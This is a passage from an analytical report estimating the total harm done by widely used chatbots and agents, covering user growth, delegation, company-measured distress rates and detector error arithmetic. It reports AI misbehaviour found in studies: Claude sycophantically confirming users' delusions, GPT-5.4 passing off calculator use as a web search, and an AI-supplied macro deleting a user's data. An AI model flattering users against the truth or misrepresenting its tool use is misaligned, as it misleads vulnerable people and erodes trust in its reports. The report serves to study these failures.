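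A company could limit common-cause failures by having different users rely on different models, but then no single correction would reach everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor generally prefer to spread control and defences widely. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they criticise attempts to stop the spread of powerful AI for relying on a single chokepoint. But a chokepoint is useful when somebody needs to withdraw a faulty model. If people have downloaded their own copies, the developer can't make them install the repaired version.

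### Minor failures and billions of uses

Low capability limits how severe each failure can be, but this gives little reassurance when the concern is the total harm from many minor failures. The arguments about discovery and correction are stronger, since a chatbot's developer can replace the model for a billion people faster than Waymo can update its cars. But they apply only to faults that somebody recognises, and a minor harm is easy to miss or to blame on something else.

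Narayanan and Kapoor draw a similar contrast between transport and social media. After a crash, investigators can usually tell whether the vehicle was at fault, and the company's reputation suffers at once. They think this helps explain why safer self-driving companies have done better in the market, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and General Motors decided to close its Cruise unit. It is extremely hard to attribute a harm to a social media product. The research is still disputed, regulators have been slow, and competition has pushed companies towards feeds that rely more heavily on recommendations. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

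Chatbots and search summaries are mostly like social media in this respect. Police record car crashes, but nobody records when people are slightly misled, whether by an AI or by what they would have read instead. Comparing these products with that baseline is still the right approach, and it could show that they do more good than harm, but the necessary measurement doesn't yet exist.

The size of the gap between AI and human error rates also matters. Waymo's cars would still crash less often than human drivers even if its estimate of the human crash rate were five times too high. For Google's AI Overviews, roughly doubling the assumed error rate of ordinary searchers was enough to change the result from a net increase in errors to a net decrease.

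## The view that reach grows with capability

On a third view, capability does determine the scale of harm, because it attracts users. People adopt a chatbot because it does something well. When it improves, more people use it, use it more often, and trust it with more important tasks. If that is right, a very capable system with few users will soon have many.

OpenAI describes its business as one in which reach grows with capability. In *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), its finance chief, Sarah Friar, writes, "Better intelligence drives broader adoption," and says that adoption then pays for the research behind the next model. *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) adds that better models "open up new work". A company raising money has reason to make this argument. Both posts are about benefits, but the same cycle would also multiply failures.

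### The growth condition

Suppose a new model multiplies the number of uses by a, the severity of each failure by b, and the failure rate by c. Total harm is then a × b × c times what it was before, so it rises whenever

a × b > 1/c

If use grows by half and failures become 20% more severe, total harm at the same failure rate is 1.8 times as large. To keep total harm constant, the failure rate must fall by 44%, to 1/1.8 of its old level. For gradual change, the growth rates add up, so harm rises when use and severity together grow faster than the failure rate falls.

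On the third view, capability drives use, severity and the failure rate. Suppose a 1% gain in capability raises use by u%, raises severity by v% and lowers the failure rate by w%. A more capable model then does more total harm if u + v is greater than w. Capability has no natural unit, and Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that a rise from 20 to 21 on an intelligence index may not mean the same as a rise from 60 to 61. But a different scale would multiply u, v and w by the same factor, so it wouldn't change whether u + v is greater than w. The comparison is still hard to make because economists have only begun to study u, and there is little evidence on v and w.

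Reach and failure rates can both change as models improve. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) assumes that buyers will pay more for a better model because they can use it for more tasks, but that each further improvement adds less. Something like this must eventually be true, because the number of people is finite. By mid-2025, 30% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT every week, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025). Once nearly everyone uses a system, its reach can grow only through heavier use, while its failure rate can keep falling. Total harm might therefore rise for some years and then decline.

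### ChatGPT from 500 million to 1.2 billion users

ChatGPT's user numbers show how demanding the condition is.

| Date | Weekly users | Compared with April 2025 | Fall in the failure rate per user per week that keeps the total constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 500 million | 1.0 | – |
| October 2025 | 800 million | 1.6 times | 38% |
| February 2026 | 900 million | 1.8 times | 44% |
| July–August 2026 | 1 billion | 2.0 times | 50% |
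| November 2026 | 1.2 billion | 2.4 times | 58% |

The first figure comes from Google's *AI has transformed the tech industry*, which says ChatGPT passed 500 million weekly users in early 2025. The next two come from The Keyword. The last comes from IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), which takes it from an interview with Adam Fry, who runs consumer products at OpenAI.

The figure of one billion users is somewhat uncertain. OpenAI announced "more than one billion active users" on July 31, but this covered all of the company's products, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), and TechSpot notes that OpenAI didn't say whether it meant weekly or monthly users. ChatGPT alone passed a billion weekly users in August, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*.

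With 2.4 times as many users, the share who meet a failure in a given week has to fall by 58% to keep the number of affected users the same. That also keeps total harm the same if severity stays constant. If each failure did twice as much damage, because people now ask about more serious matters, the share would have to fall by 79%.

A rate per message would probably have to fall further than a rate per user. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at first. If the average user had increased their use that much since April 2025, there would be 3.6 times as many messages, and the rate per message would have to fall by 72%. These figures are likely too high, because a fast-growing service always has many new users whose use has not yet grown that much.

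Newcomers may also differ from earlier users. The same OpenAI data show the fastest relative growth in less developed countries, and more than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English. Suppose 1% of the original 500 million users met a failure each week, and a better model cut this to 0.8%. If the 700 million newcomers use languages that the model handles less well, and 2% of them meet a failure, the average rate rises to 1.5%. The number of affected users goes from 5 million to 18 million, even though the model improved for everyone who already used it. (These rates are invented. OpenAI has not published failure rates by language alongside its user numbers.)

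None of this shows that better models caused the growth. ChatGPT improved between 2025 and 2026, but it also had more time to spread by word of mouth, and more people had access to cheap plans. Compared at the same age, TikTok, whose main attraction is a feed of videos, was ahead of ChatGPT for about two and a half years.

The timing of individual releases gives mixed evidence for this view. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*, citing a report by The Information, says that growth slowed in the autumn of 2025 after a backlash against GPT-5 and stronger competition. GPT-5 was more intelligent than GPT-4o, but many users preferred the older model's style, and OpenAI brought it back. A year later, growth sped up. Going from 900 million to a billion users had taken more than five months, but Fry said the next 200 million took 60 days, starting around the time of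 OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6 Astra. Even this timing is not entirely clear, because OpenAI was already citing a "collective" 1.2 billion in late September.

### What brings users to a model

People's choices among competing models are better evidence. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracks three model releases on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models. Use of each new model jumped and then levelled off within a few weeks. This fits the third view, but total harm depends just as much on what happened to the other models.

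When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell, while use of competitors' models showed no obvious change. In a case like this, the better model mostly replaces a worse one, so reach hardly changes, and total harm falls if the new model fails less often.

Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, by contrast, seems to have added new use. It quickly overtook every model Fradkin compared it with, yet none of them lost users when it was released. But it was fast and cheap rather than one of the most capable models. The third release, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was among the best on benchmarks and also seemed to expand the market, though developers could at first use it for free.

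So only one of the three fits the third view well, and in that case the price was zero. OpenRouter was also growing fast, from around 50 billion to over 250 billion tokens (short chunks of text) a day in three months. Some of the apparent new use may have come from developers who had bought the same models elsewhere.

*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) uses votes from LMArena to estimate how much more users got out of the models available in July 2025 than those available a year before. LMArena users compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them, which removes the effects of brand and habit. Greater intelligence accounted for 61% of the gain for the average user, and 71% for coding. This is good evidence that people value capability, although the votes measure how much people like the answers, not how many sign up.

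Tone, readability and formatting made up most of the rest. For practical guidance they accounted for 44% to 47% of the gain, and people ask chatbots for guidance far more often than for code. Caoui also found that users strongly dislike negative or tentative answers. This is a worrying problem for the third view, because a developer can win users by making its model more cheerful and more certain without making it more capable. A model that is too cheerful and too certain fails more often, so reach and the failure rate would then rise together.

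In an Epoch AI survey of American voters, about 58% of those who had used AI in the past week had looked up information with it, while only 18% had used it for technical tasks. Epoch AI wonders how much typical users benefit when models get better at advanced mathematics or coding. They might benefit anyway, since models that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. But only a small fraction of users regularly turn on the "thinking" modes, where much of the recent progress has occurred.

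### Reach without the best model

The clearest counterexamples are assistants that companies put inside products people already had. Meta AI, which was added to WhatsApp and Instagram, reached a billion monthly users 20 months after launch, by Meta's count. Google's Gemini, which came on Android phones, took about 41 months. ChatGPT took about 44 months to reach a billion weekly users, a stricter measure. AI Overviews in Google Search are a similar case, and their wrong answers per search increased even as accuracy improved.

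A user count can exaggerate reach. Epoch AI says that nobody outside Meta knows how many of Meta AI's billion users opened the assistant by accident, and Meta AI was far behind ChatGPT in Epoch's American poll. The News in Data cites an estimate by the research firm Sensor Tower that Gemini had 662 million monthly users in May 2026, when Google announced 900 million. By the same method, Anthropic's Claude had about 245 million, less than a quarter of ChatGPT's 1.1 billion, although Anthropic's models were among the most advanced. But Claude's mobile app was growing much faster, with about 17 times as many users in August 2026 as a year earlier. A capable model may gain users slowly if its company has no popular product to put it in.

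Most people also don't pay. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* puts paying ChatGPT users at just over 100 million in December 2026, or about 8% of the total. Companies generally limit how much free users can use their strongest models, so a company's most-used model is often not its best. If that model makes more mistakes, applying the best model's failure rate to everyone would underestimate the harm.

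Businesses make similar choices when they do pay. Demirer and colleagues combined data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud service, and found that models well below the most intelligent one available handled at least 90% of the text. Programmers chose models near the top, while people used much weaker ones for translation and role-play. Failures of the weaker models could do more harm, because a lonely person who talks to a role-playing character every night may be more vulnerable than a programmer whose code has a bug.

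It is unclear how much use grows when prices fall. Demirer and colleagues looked at daily price changes among companies selling the same model, and estimated that a 10% cut brings a seller slightly more than 10% more use. Much of that use must move from other sellers, so total reach grows by less. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, compared different models and found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model in that series, by 80%. Extended to a cut that large, the first estimate gives about five times as much use and the second gives roughly 10% more.

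A low price isn't enough to make a model widely used. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cost about 90% less than closed models of similar measured intelligence, yet Demirer and colleagues found that their share of the text on OpenRouter always stayed below 30%. Aubakirova and colleagues put the share at about a third by late 2025. Wide availability doesn't guarantee users either. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) describes an open model, QwQ-32B, that many companies offered but few customers used. Switching models takes work, and developers have often already tested their software with another one. These figures leave out copies that people run on their own computers.

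Price and capability are linked, though, because cheap models can now do what only expensive ones could a few years ago. According to Demirer and colleagues, the price of the performance that only the best models offered in 2023 has since fallen about a thousandfold. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that the price of the cheapest class of models halves every 1.1 years, while the price of the best models shows no steady fall. Customers also seem to spend some of the savings on quality. The journal version of the Demirer study, which asator quotes in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, reports that the median intelligence score of models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025.

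The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of the third view. A system has to be good enough at a task before many people will use it for that, so the number of possible uses gradually grows as systems become more capable. Among systems that are good enough, price, habit and placement seem to matter more than which one is best. Capability thus predicts how reach grows over several years better than it predicts which product has the greatest reach today.

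### When users hand over the task

Capability matters more when people let a system act instead of just asking it for advice. An agent, meaning an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision, can edit files, send messages or buy things. People are unlikely to delegate long tasks to a model that loses track after a few minutes, so more capable models will be given more of this work. Delegation can increase total harm even if the number of users stays the same, because each task has more steps and a mistake at any step may be more serious.

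To include this, the formula needs to count steps:

H = tasks × steps per task × failure rate per step × severity

Suppose a chatbot answers a question in one step and fails 0.1% of the time, while an agent with the same failure rate per step takes 50 steps to finish a task. If failures are independent, the agent makes at least one mistake in 4.9% of tasks. To bring that down to 0.1%, its failure rate would have to fall to about one step in 50,000.

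The calculation is too pessimistic about agents that repair their own mistakes, as good ones often do, and too optimistic if an early mistake, such as misunderstanding the request, ruins the work that follows. Severity probably changes more than either of these. A person can reject a bad answer, but if an agent deletes the wrong folder, the damage may be done before anyone looks.

A small number of users who delegate work to AI could therefore account for a large share of the total harm. In February 2026, ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users and OpenAI's coding agent Codex had 1.6 million, according to ITdaily's *ChatGPT reaches 900 million weekly active users*. ChatGPT thus had about 560 times as many users. If a Codex user's work involved 50 times as many steps as a chatbot user's, with the same failure rate per step, each Codex failure would have to do only about 11 times as much damage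 for the two groups to suffer equal harm. These multiples are not measurements, but they would not be surprising.

How far delegation has spread depends on what one counts. Friar reports that agentic work through Codex makes up 99.8% of the text that models produce each week across OpenAI, apparently meaning the company's own use. OpenAI's research organisation uses 3.1 working days of agent effort for each day of human work. OpenAI's staff are hardly typical, and agents produce so much text that their share of it is a poor guide to their share of tasks. Neither figure measures how often the agents fail or what happens when they do.

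The change is smaller among the general public. In OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* (2025), 49% of messages asked for information or advice and 40% asked the model to do something. But "doing" included drafting a letter, which a person can read before sending. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) finds that people are more than twice as likely to ask ChatGPT to do something at work as outside it, where requests for information or advice are still the largest category. This may change soon. OpenAI gave its latest user figures at a briefing about personal agents, and if 1% of ChatGPT's users adopted one, that would be 12 million people, more than seven times the number who used Codex in February.

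Delegation is the best argument for the third view, because capability directly raises severity and the user can't get the same result from a weak model with good placement. It also undermines the claim that early systems can do only limited damage per mistake, which was easier to believe when they could only talk.

### Where the three views part

Supporters of all three views can accept the same formula, but they disagree about what to put into it, and some of their disagreements aren't about numbers.

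Checking the growth condition requires failure rates from two dates, measured in the same unit. Published rates often count different things. One may count bad replies, while another counts conversations in which the user seems to be in trouble, regardless of what the model wrote. If a company counts troubled users, its total will rise 2.4-fold when its user base does, even if the system never hurts anyone.

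A chatbot with over a billion users will have many users who are ill, lonely or suicidal, as any group that size does. The reach view holds only if the system causes at least some of the harm these users suffer. People who think early failures stay bounded can reply that most of that harm would have happened anyway, and that the system may even have prevented some.

The views also differ on whether a tiny average effect matters. If a system makes a billion people very slightly worse off, this is a large harm on the reach view, but a sceptic may call it noise or too small for anyone to care about. On the third view, a tiny effect may grow as people use the system more often and for more important things.

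The case for early release depends on how soon developers catch faults, either in tests before release or afterwards from users. Fast growth makes delay more harmful. At the rate Fry described, a fault that took 60 days to find would reach 20% more people at the end of that period than at the start.

Finally, the formula treats a million small harms as equal to one harm a million times as large. Some people think no number of misled or irritated users could be as bad as a single catastrophe. They could accept every estimate of the harm that widely used chatbots do and still worry more about a capable system that few people use.

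## What companies have measured in real conversations

OpenAI and Anthropic have searched their users' conversations for signs of trouble and published how often they found them. OpenAI counted users who seemed to be in distress, regardless of how well ChatGPT responded. Anthropic mostly counted conversations in which its model, Claude, behaved in a way that could mislead someone, so its figures are much closer to a failure rate.

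### Users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the weekly share of users and messages that show three kinds of trouble. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* multiplies the weekly rates for users by the 800 million people then using ChatGPT each week.

| Sign of trouble | Share of users per week | Share of messages | People per week |
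|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The user rate for suicide covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message rate also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts in general. Some users show more than one kind of trouble, so adding the groups together to get almost 3 million would count those people more than once.

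The message rates are lower partly because people in distress also write about other things. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) cites a figure of 2.6 billion ChatGPT messages a day in June 2025, or about 18 billion a week. If 0.01% of them showed signs of psychosis or mania, that would be 1.8 million messages a week, or only about three for each of the 560,000 users. ChatGPT had grown by October, so the average was probably a little higher.

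A weekly rate also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. If 1.2 million people show suicidal intent each week, the yearly total could be from 1.2 million, if they are the same people every week, to about 62 million, if they are different people every week.

### How often ChatGPT replied badly

Estimating the number of failures requires knowing what share of users in distress received a poor reply. OpenAI reported only how much the rate of poor replies had fallen. The updated model broke the company's guidelines 65% less often than the August 2025 version of GPT-5 in difficult mental health conversations and in those about suicide, and about 80% less often in conversations about attachment.

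A percentage fall is hard to interpret without the starting rate. If 20% of the 1.2 million users with suicidal intent used to get a poor reply each week, a 65% fall would leave 84,000 still getting one. If only 2% used to get one, it would leave 8,400.

On more than 1,000 test conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI's updated model followed the guidelines 91% of the time. OpenAI picked the test cases because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Applying the 9% failure rate to 1.2 million users would give 108,000 people a week, which is presumably too high, but the test doesn't show by how much.

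Even the size of the improvement differed between the test and real use.

| Topic | Fall in poor replies in real use | Fall in poor replies on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 65% | 89% (from 73% to 8%) |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% (from 23% to 9%) |
| Emotional attachment | about 80% | 94% (from 50% to 3%) |

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives more evidence that hard test cases are a poor guide to rates in real conversations. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between OpenAI models. Results on hard prompts predicted the direction of the change in only seven of them, about as often as a coin toss.

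OpenAI also asked clinicians to compare the updated model's replies with GPT-4o's. They judged that the updated model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies, depending on the topic. But any two clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, so any count of poor replies depends partly on who is judging.

### Anthropic's 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025, to find out how often a conversation could lead people to form false beliefs, adopt moral judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. The researchers call this possibility "disempowerment potential".

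To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations that had little relevance, such as purely technical work, or in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales. On the scale for false beliefs, which the researchers call reality distortion potential, a conversation is mild if Claude doesn't correct a wrong statistic and severe if Claude confirms a delusion or makes information up.

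Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had become real, or "actualized", such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted. The last column of the table applies the rates to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. The researchers made this projection for the top two rows, and this report extends it to the other two.

| Finding | Share of conversations | Conversations per day at 100 million |
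|---|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Severe user vulnerability | about 1 in 300 | about 300,000 |
| Actualized reality distortion | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Actualized action distortion | 0.018% | 18,000 |

Severe vulnerability means the user is in an acute crisis or immediate danger. Like OpenAI's figures, it describes the user, not the quality of the answer. Reality distortion potential does describe Claude's behaviour, but it isn't a count of harms, since the user may not have believed what Claude said.

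The 0.048% rate of actualized reality distortion, about 720 of the 1.5 million conversations, comes closest to measuring actual effects. The researchers looked for actualized distortion in moderate cases as well as severe ones, so dividing 0.048% by the 0.076% rate of severe cases doesn't show that 63% of severe cases became real. At least 7,200 conversations had moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, and no more than about a tenth of these showed signs that it had become real.

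In one group of about 50 conversations, people came to believe in conspiracies or secret surveillance, and some ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements as a result. Most still held these beliefs when the conversation ended.

The researchers think their figures for actualized distortion are probably too low. They could only see each conversation on its own, and someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

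The projection assumes that other chatbots fail as often as Claude and that people use them for similar things. Software development made up about 40% of Claude conversations, and less than 1% of those had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any kind. The rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% in those about health. A chatbot that people use less for programming and more for personal advice could therefore have a much higher average rate, even if it behaved like Claude on each topic. A less agreeable model could have a lower one.

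Sharma and colleagues call 100 million conversations a day a conservative estimate, given the size of ChatGPT's audience.

### Users often like the risky conversations

The most common cause of reality distortion potential was sycophancy, meaning that Claude agreed with or flattered the user at the expense of the truth. Claude rarely made things up outright. In the severe cases, users often already suspected that someone was persecuting them or believed that they had a divine mission. Claude confirmed these ideas, and the users built on them over dozens of messages.

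Users seem to like conversations that could disempower them. Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation, whether the risk involved false beliefs, moral judgments or actions. Even conversations in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief were rated above average. Ratings were below average only when there were signs, often including regret, that the user had actually made a judgment or taken an action out of line with their own values.

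Wide use is therefore unlikely to expose such failures quickly, since few people report an answer they enjoyed.

The ratings are limited because each applies to a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer.

Training on ratings like these could make the problem worse. To check, the researchers tested a preference model, which scores answers during training according to what people are likely to prefer. They used 360 invented prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, and used the model to select from up to 32 answers to each. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as answers picked at random. So the model didn't favor such answers, as users appeared to, but it didn't make them less common either.

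Among the rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in topics can't fully explain the increase. The sharp rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the people giving ratings may also have changed. If better models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people will leave feedback about those mistakes, and risky conversations will make up a larger share of the rated ones.

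### Why rare events are hard to count

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis, and a detector catches 90% of these conversations but wrongly flags 0.1% of all the others. In a million conversations, the detector finds 90 of the 100 real cases and also flags about 1,000 ordinary conversations. Only about 8% of the roughly 1,090 flagged conversations are real cases. A company that reported the number of flags as the number of cases would exaggerate the problem about elevenfold.

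If the company knows its detector's false alarm rate, it can subtract the expected false alarms, but a tiny mistake in that rate has a large effect on the result. Suppose the true rate is 0.1% but the company believes it is 0.09%. It then subtracts 900 false alarms instead of 1,000, attributes the remaining 190 flags to real cases, and estimates a prevalence of 2.1 in 10,000, more than double the true figure. It would have to check the detector on about 400,000 ordinary conversations to tell the two rates apart with reasonable confidence.

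Having people read the flagged conversations is easier. In 1,000 of them, they would find about 83 real cases, enough for a decent estimate of the detector's precision. But this wouldn't show how many cases the detector had missed. The ten missed cases are spread among almost 999,000 unflagged conversations, so someone would have to read about 100,000 of those to find one.

OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases, and that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. The announcement doesn't give the detector's precision or the share of cases the detector misses.

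False alarms can also add up when a company converts a count of flagged messages into a count of users. At the June 2025 volume, 800 million users would each send an average of about 23 messages a week. If one flagged message is enough to count someone, a detector that wrongly flags one message in 33,000 would put about 0.07% of users in the psychosis group even if none of them were ill. OpenAI's figures work out to about three flagged messages per flagged user, which suggests that the flags cluster in certain people, as real symptoms would, though a novelist writing dialogue for a deluded character could also produce a cluster.

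Anthropic's rates have a similar weakness. The range Sharma and colleagues give for actualized reality distortion, from 0.045% to 0.052%, accounts for chance in which conversations were sampled but not for grading errors. More than 95% of Opus's grades were within one level of a human's grade, but a difference of one level can still confuse a moderate case with a severe one.

Moderate cases are much more common than severe ones, so grading some of them too harshly could greatly inflate the severe count. Of the 7,200 or more conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, about 1,140 were graded severe and at least 6,000 moderate. If 600 of those graded severe were actually moderate, more than half of the severe cases would be mistakes. The first filter caused an error in the other direction by missing a little over 10% of the conversations that should have reached Opus.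 The researchers say their figures aren't high-precision estimates.

The rates are still useful. They would have to be 100 times too high for the true number of severe conversations at a large chatbot to be hundreds a day rather than tens of thousands. But a difference of a few hundredths of a percentage point between two companies, or between two years, may reflect the detectors more than the chatbots.

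### Failures that users don't mention

Most users don't complain about failures, so a company that waits for complaints instead of building a detector will miss many of them. Potts and Sudhof studied 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote. They had Claude Opus 4.6 identify failures, which ranged from false answers to answers that missed what the user wanted. It found failures in 63% of the conversations.

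In 79% of the failed conversations, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. Only 12% contained a clear sign, and 9% were mixed. Counting only the clear cases would therefore understate the number of failures by a factor of about eight.

Many failures showed no sign partly because 63% of the conversations contained just one message from the user, who then had no chance to object. In longer conversations, the share of failures without any sign fell to 50%. The most common pattern was that the user left, though people also leave when they have what they came for. In another common pattern, ChatGPT gave a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepted it.

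The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, so the 63% failure rate is out of date. Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. Failures fell from about 42% for the original answers to under 10%, but the great majority would still have gone unnoticed. (No real user was there to respond to the new answers, so this part relies on the AI's judgment of which failures a user would notice.)

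Users were most likely to point out failures in software development. Programmers can often see that code doesn't work, while someone who asks about history or a friend's motives usually can't tell that an answer is wrong. Complaints will therefore make a chatbot look worse at programming, relative to other tasks, than it really is.

A company can also search for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used its models to do this across millions of conversations. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a breach of the company's Model Spec, its rules for how models should behave. One user had run an Excel macro from ChatGPT that deleted entire rows of data. In some cases, the models doing the search found problems that the user didn't seem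 to have noticed.

Searching conversations that went badly is a good way to find breaches but would be a poor way to count them. If, hypothetically, 5% of conversations went badly and these were twice as likely as the rest to contain a breach, they would account for only about 10% of all breaches. The search is also likely to miss people who enjoy being told their delusion is true.

### Newer figures

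OpenAI's newest rates come from a more direct count of failures. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They had an AI grade individual replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tools or producing forbidden sexual content. One kind, "calculator hacking", occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains that the model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search.

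This is about half the rate at which Claude showed severe reality distortion potential, although one rate is per reply and the other per conversation. The two failures differ far more in severity than in rate. Passing off a sum as a search is dishonest but will rarely hurt anyone, whereas confirming a delusion might. Adding up all 20 kinds of misbehaviour would therefore give a total failure rate with no useful average severity to multiply it by.

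These rates also can't be applied to every ChatGPT message, because the study covered only the "Thinking" models, which few people use regularly. It left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

There is less news about users in distress. Platformer hoped in October 2025 that OpenAI would publish updated figures within six months or a year, but the company's later announcements focus on tests:

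- OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that, in difficult test conversations, a new safety feature improved GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for threats to others.
- OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a test that the company developed with more than 80 mental health experts. It covers everyday problems as well as emergencies.

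OpenAI has also published figures on teenagers, but they measure how much teenagers use ChatGPT. The average is under 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2% talk to it for more than three hours without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The average is a poor guide to the small group whose conversations run longest.

If the rates from October 2025 still held, ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users in November 2026 would include 840,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.8 million with signs of suicidal intent. Newer models probably respond better to these users. Transluce, an independent research group, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 versions of leading AI systems released between May 2024 and July 2026. The newer models handled obvious crises much better but still sometimes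 struggled when a user asked for a story or roleplay about suicide.

Outsiders can rarely check the companies' own rates because, as OpenAI acknowledges, real conversations are private and labs usually can't share them. OpenAI and Anthropic took the unusual step of giving Transluce anonymised information about how people in distress use their chatbots, which it used to make its simulated users more realistic.

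## Whether chatbots cause the distress found in their conversations

OpenAI estimated that 1.2 million people a week showed signs of suicidal intent in conversations with ChatGPT. That could be true whether the chatbot saves lives or contributes to deaths, since many people who write to a chatbot in despair felt that way before they opened it.

### From distress to harm

A chatbot harms someone in distress if it replies badly and the reply leaves them worse off than they would have been otherwise, for example if they had called a friend, searched the web or told nobody. The harm can range from a bad night to death. Decent data exist for only part of this sequence of events.

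| Link in the chain | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A user is in distress | OpenAI's weekly estimates, which include an unknown number of false alarms |
| The chatbot replies badly | Failure rates on deliberately hard tests, and percentage improvements in real use with no starting rate |
| The user ends up worse off than without the chatbot | Patient records and lawsuits, plus experiments on much milder outcomes |
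| Severity | Individual cases |

The third link is the weakest, and it can also run the other way, because a good reply may leave someone better off. If D is the number of users in distress and q the share who get a poor reply, the net harm is

D × [q × a − (1 − q) × b] × s

where a is how much a poor reply raises the chance of a bad outcome, b is how much any other reply lowers it, and s is the severity of that outcome.

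The updated model failed 9% of the time on OpenAI's hard test. If 9% of the 1.2 million users with suicidal intent each week also got a poor reply, and a poor reply raised the chance of suicide by one in 100,000, poor replies would cause about one death a week. If every other reply lowered the chance by one in a million, those replies would prevent about one death a week, and the net effect would be about zero. If they lowered it by two in a million, the chatbot would prevent about one more death a week than it caused. Nobody has measured either effect with anything like this precision.

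The chain also leaves out the possibility that a chatbot might cause distress in someone who had none, perhaps without sending any reply that looks bad on its own. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. It lists disrupted sleep, compulsive use and withdrawal from other people as harms that can occur even when nothing in the conversation is overtly unsafe. A test that grades single replies would miss these harms.

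### The suicides that would happen anyway

The World Health Organization puts the global suicide rate at about 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 72,000 of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in October 2025 would die by suicide in a year, or roughly 1,400 a week, even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. For the 1.2 billion people who used it each week in November 2026, the figure would be about 2,100 a week.

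This baseline is rough because ChatGPT's users aren't a random sample of the world's population, and suicide rates vary a lot by age, sex and country. But it would have to be wrong by a very large factor to overturn the conclusion that a small percentage change in the rate involves many people. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the suicide rate among 800 million users by 1%, about 720 more or fewer people would die each year.

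A weekly ChatGPT user who dies will usually have used it within about a week of their death, so recent use alone is not evidence that it contributed. The content of the conversation is better evidence, but someone who would have died anyway might also have talked to ChatGPT about suicide, just as they might have searched for it online.

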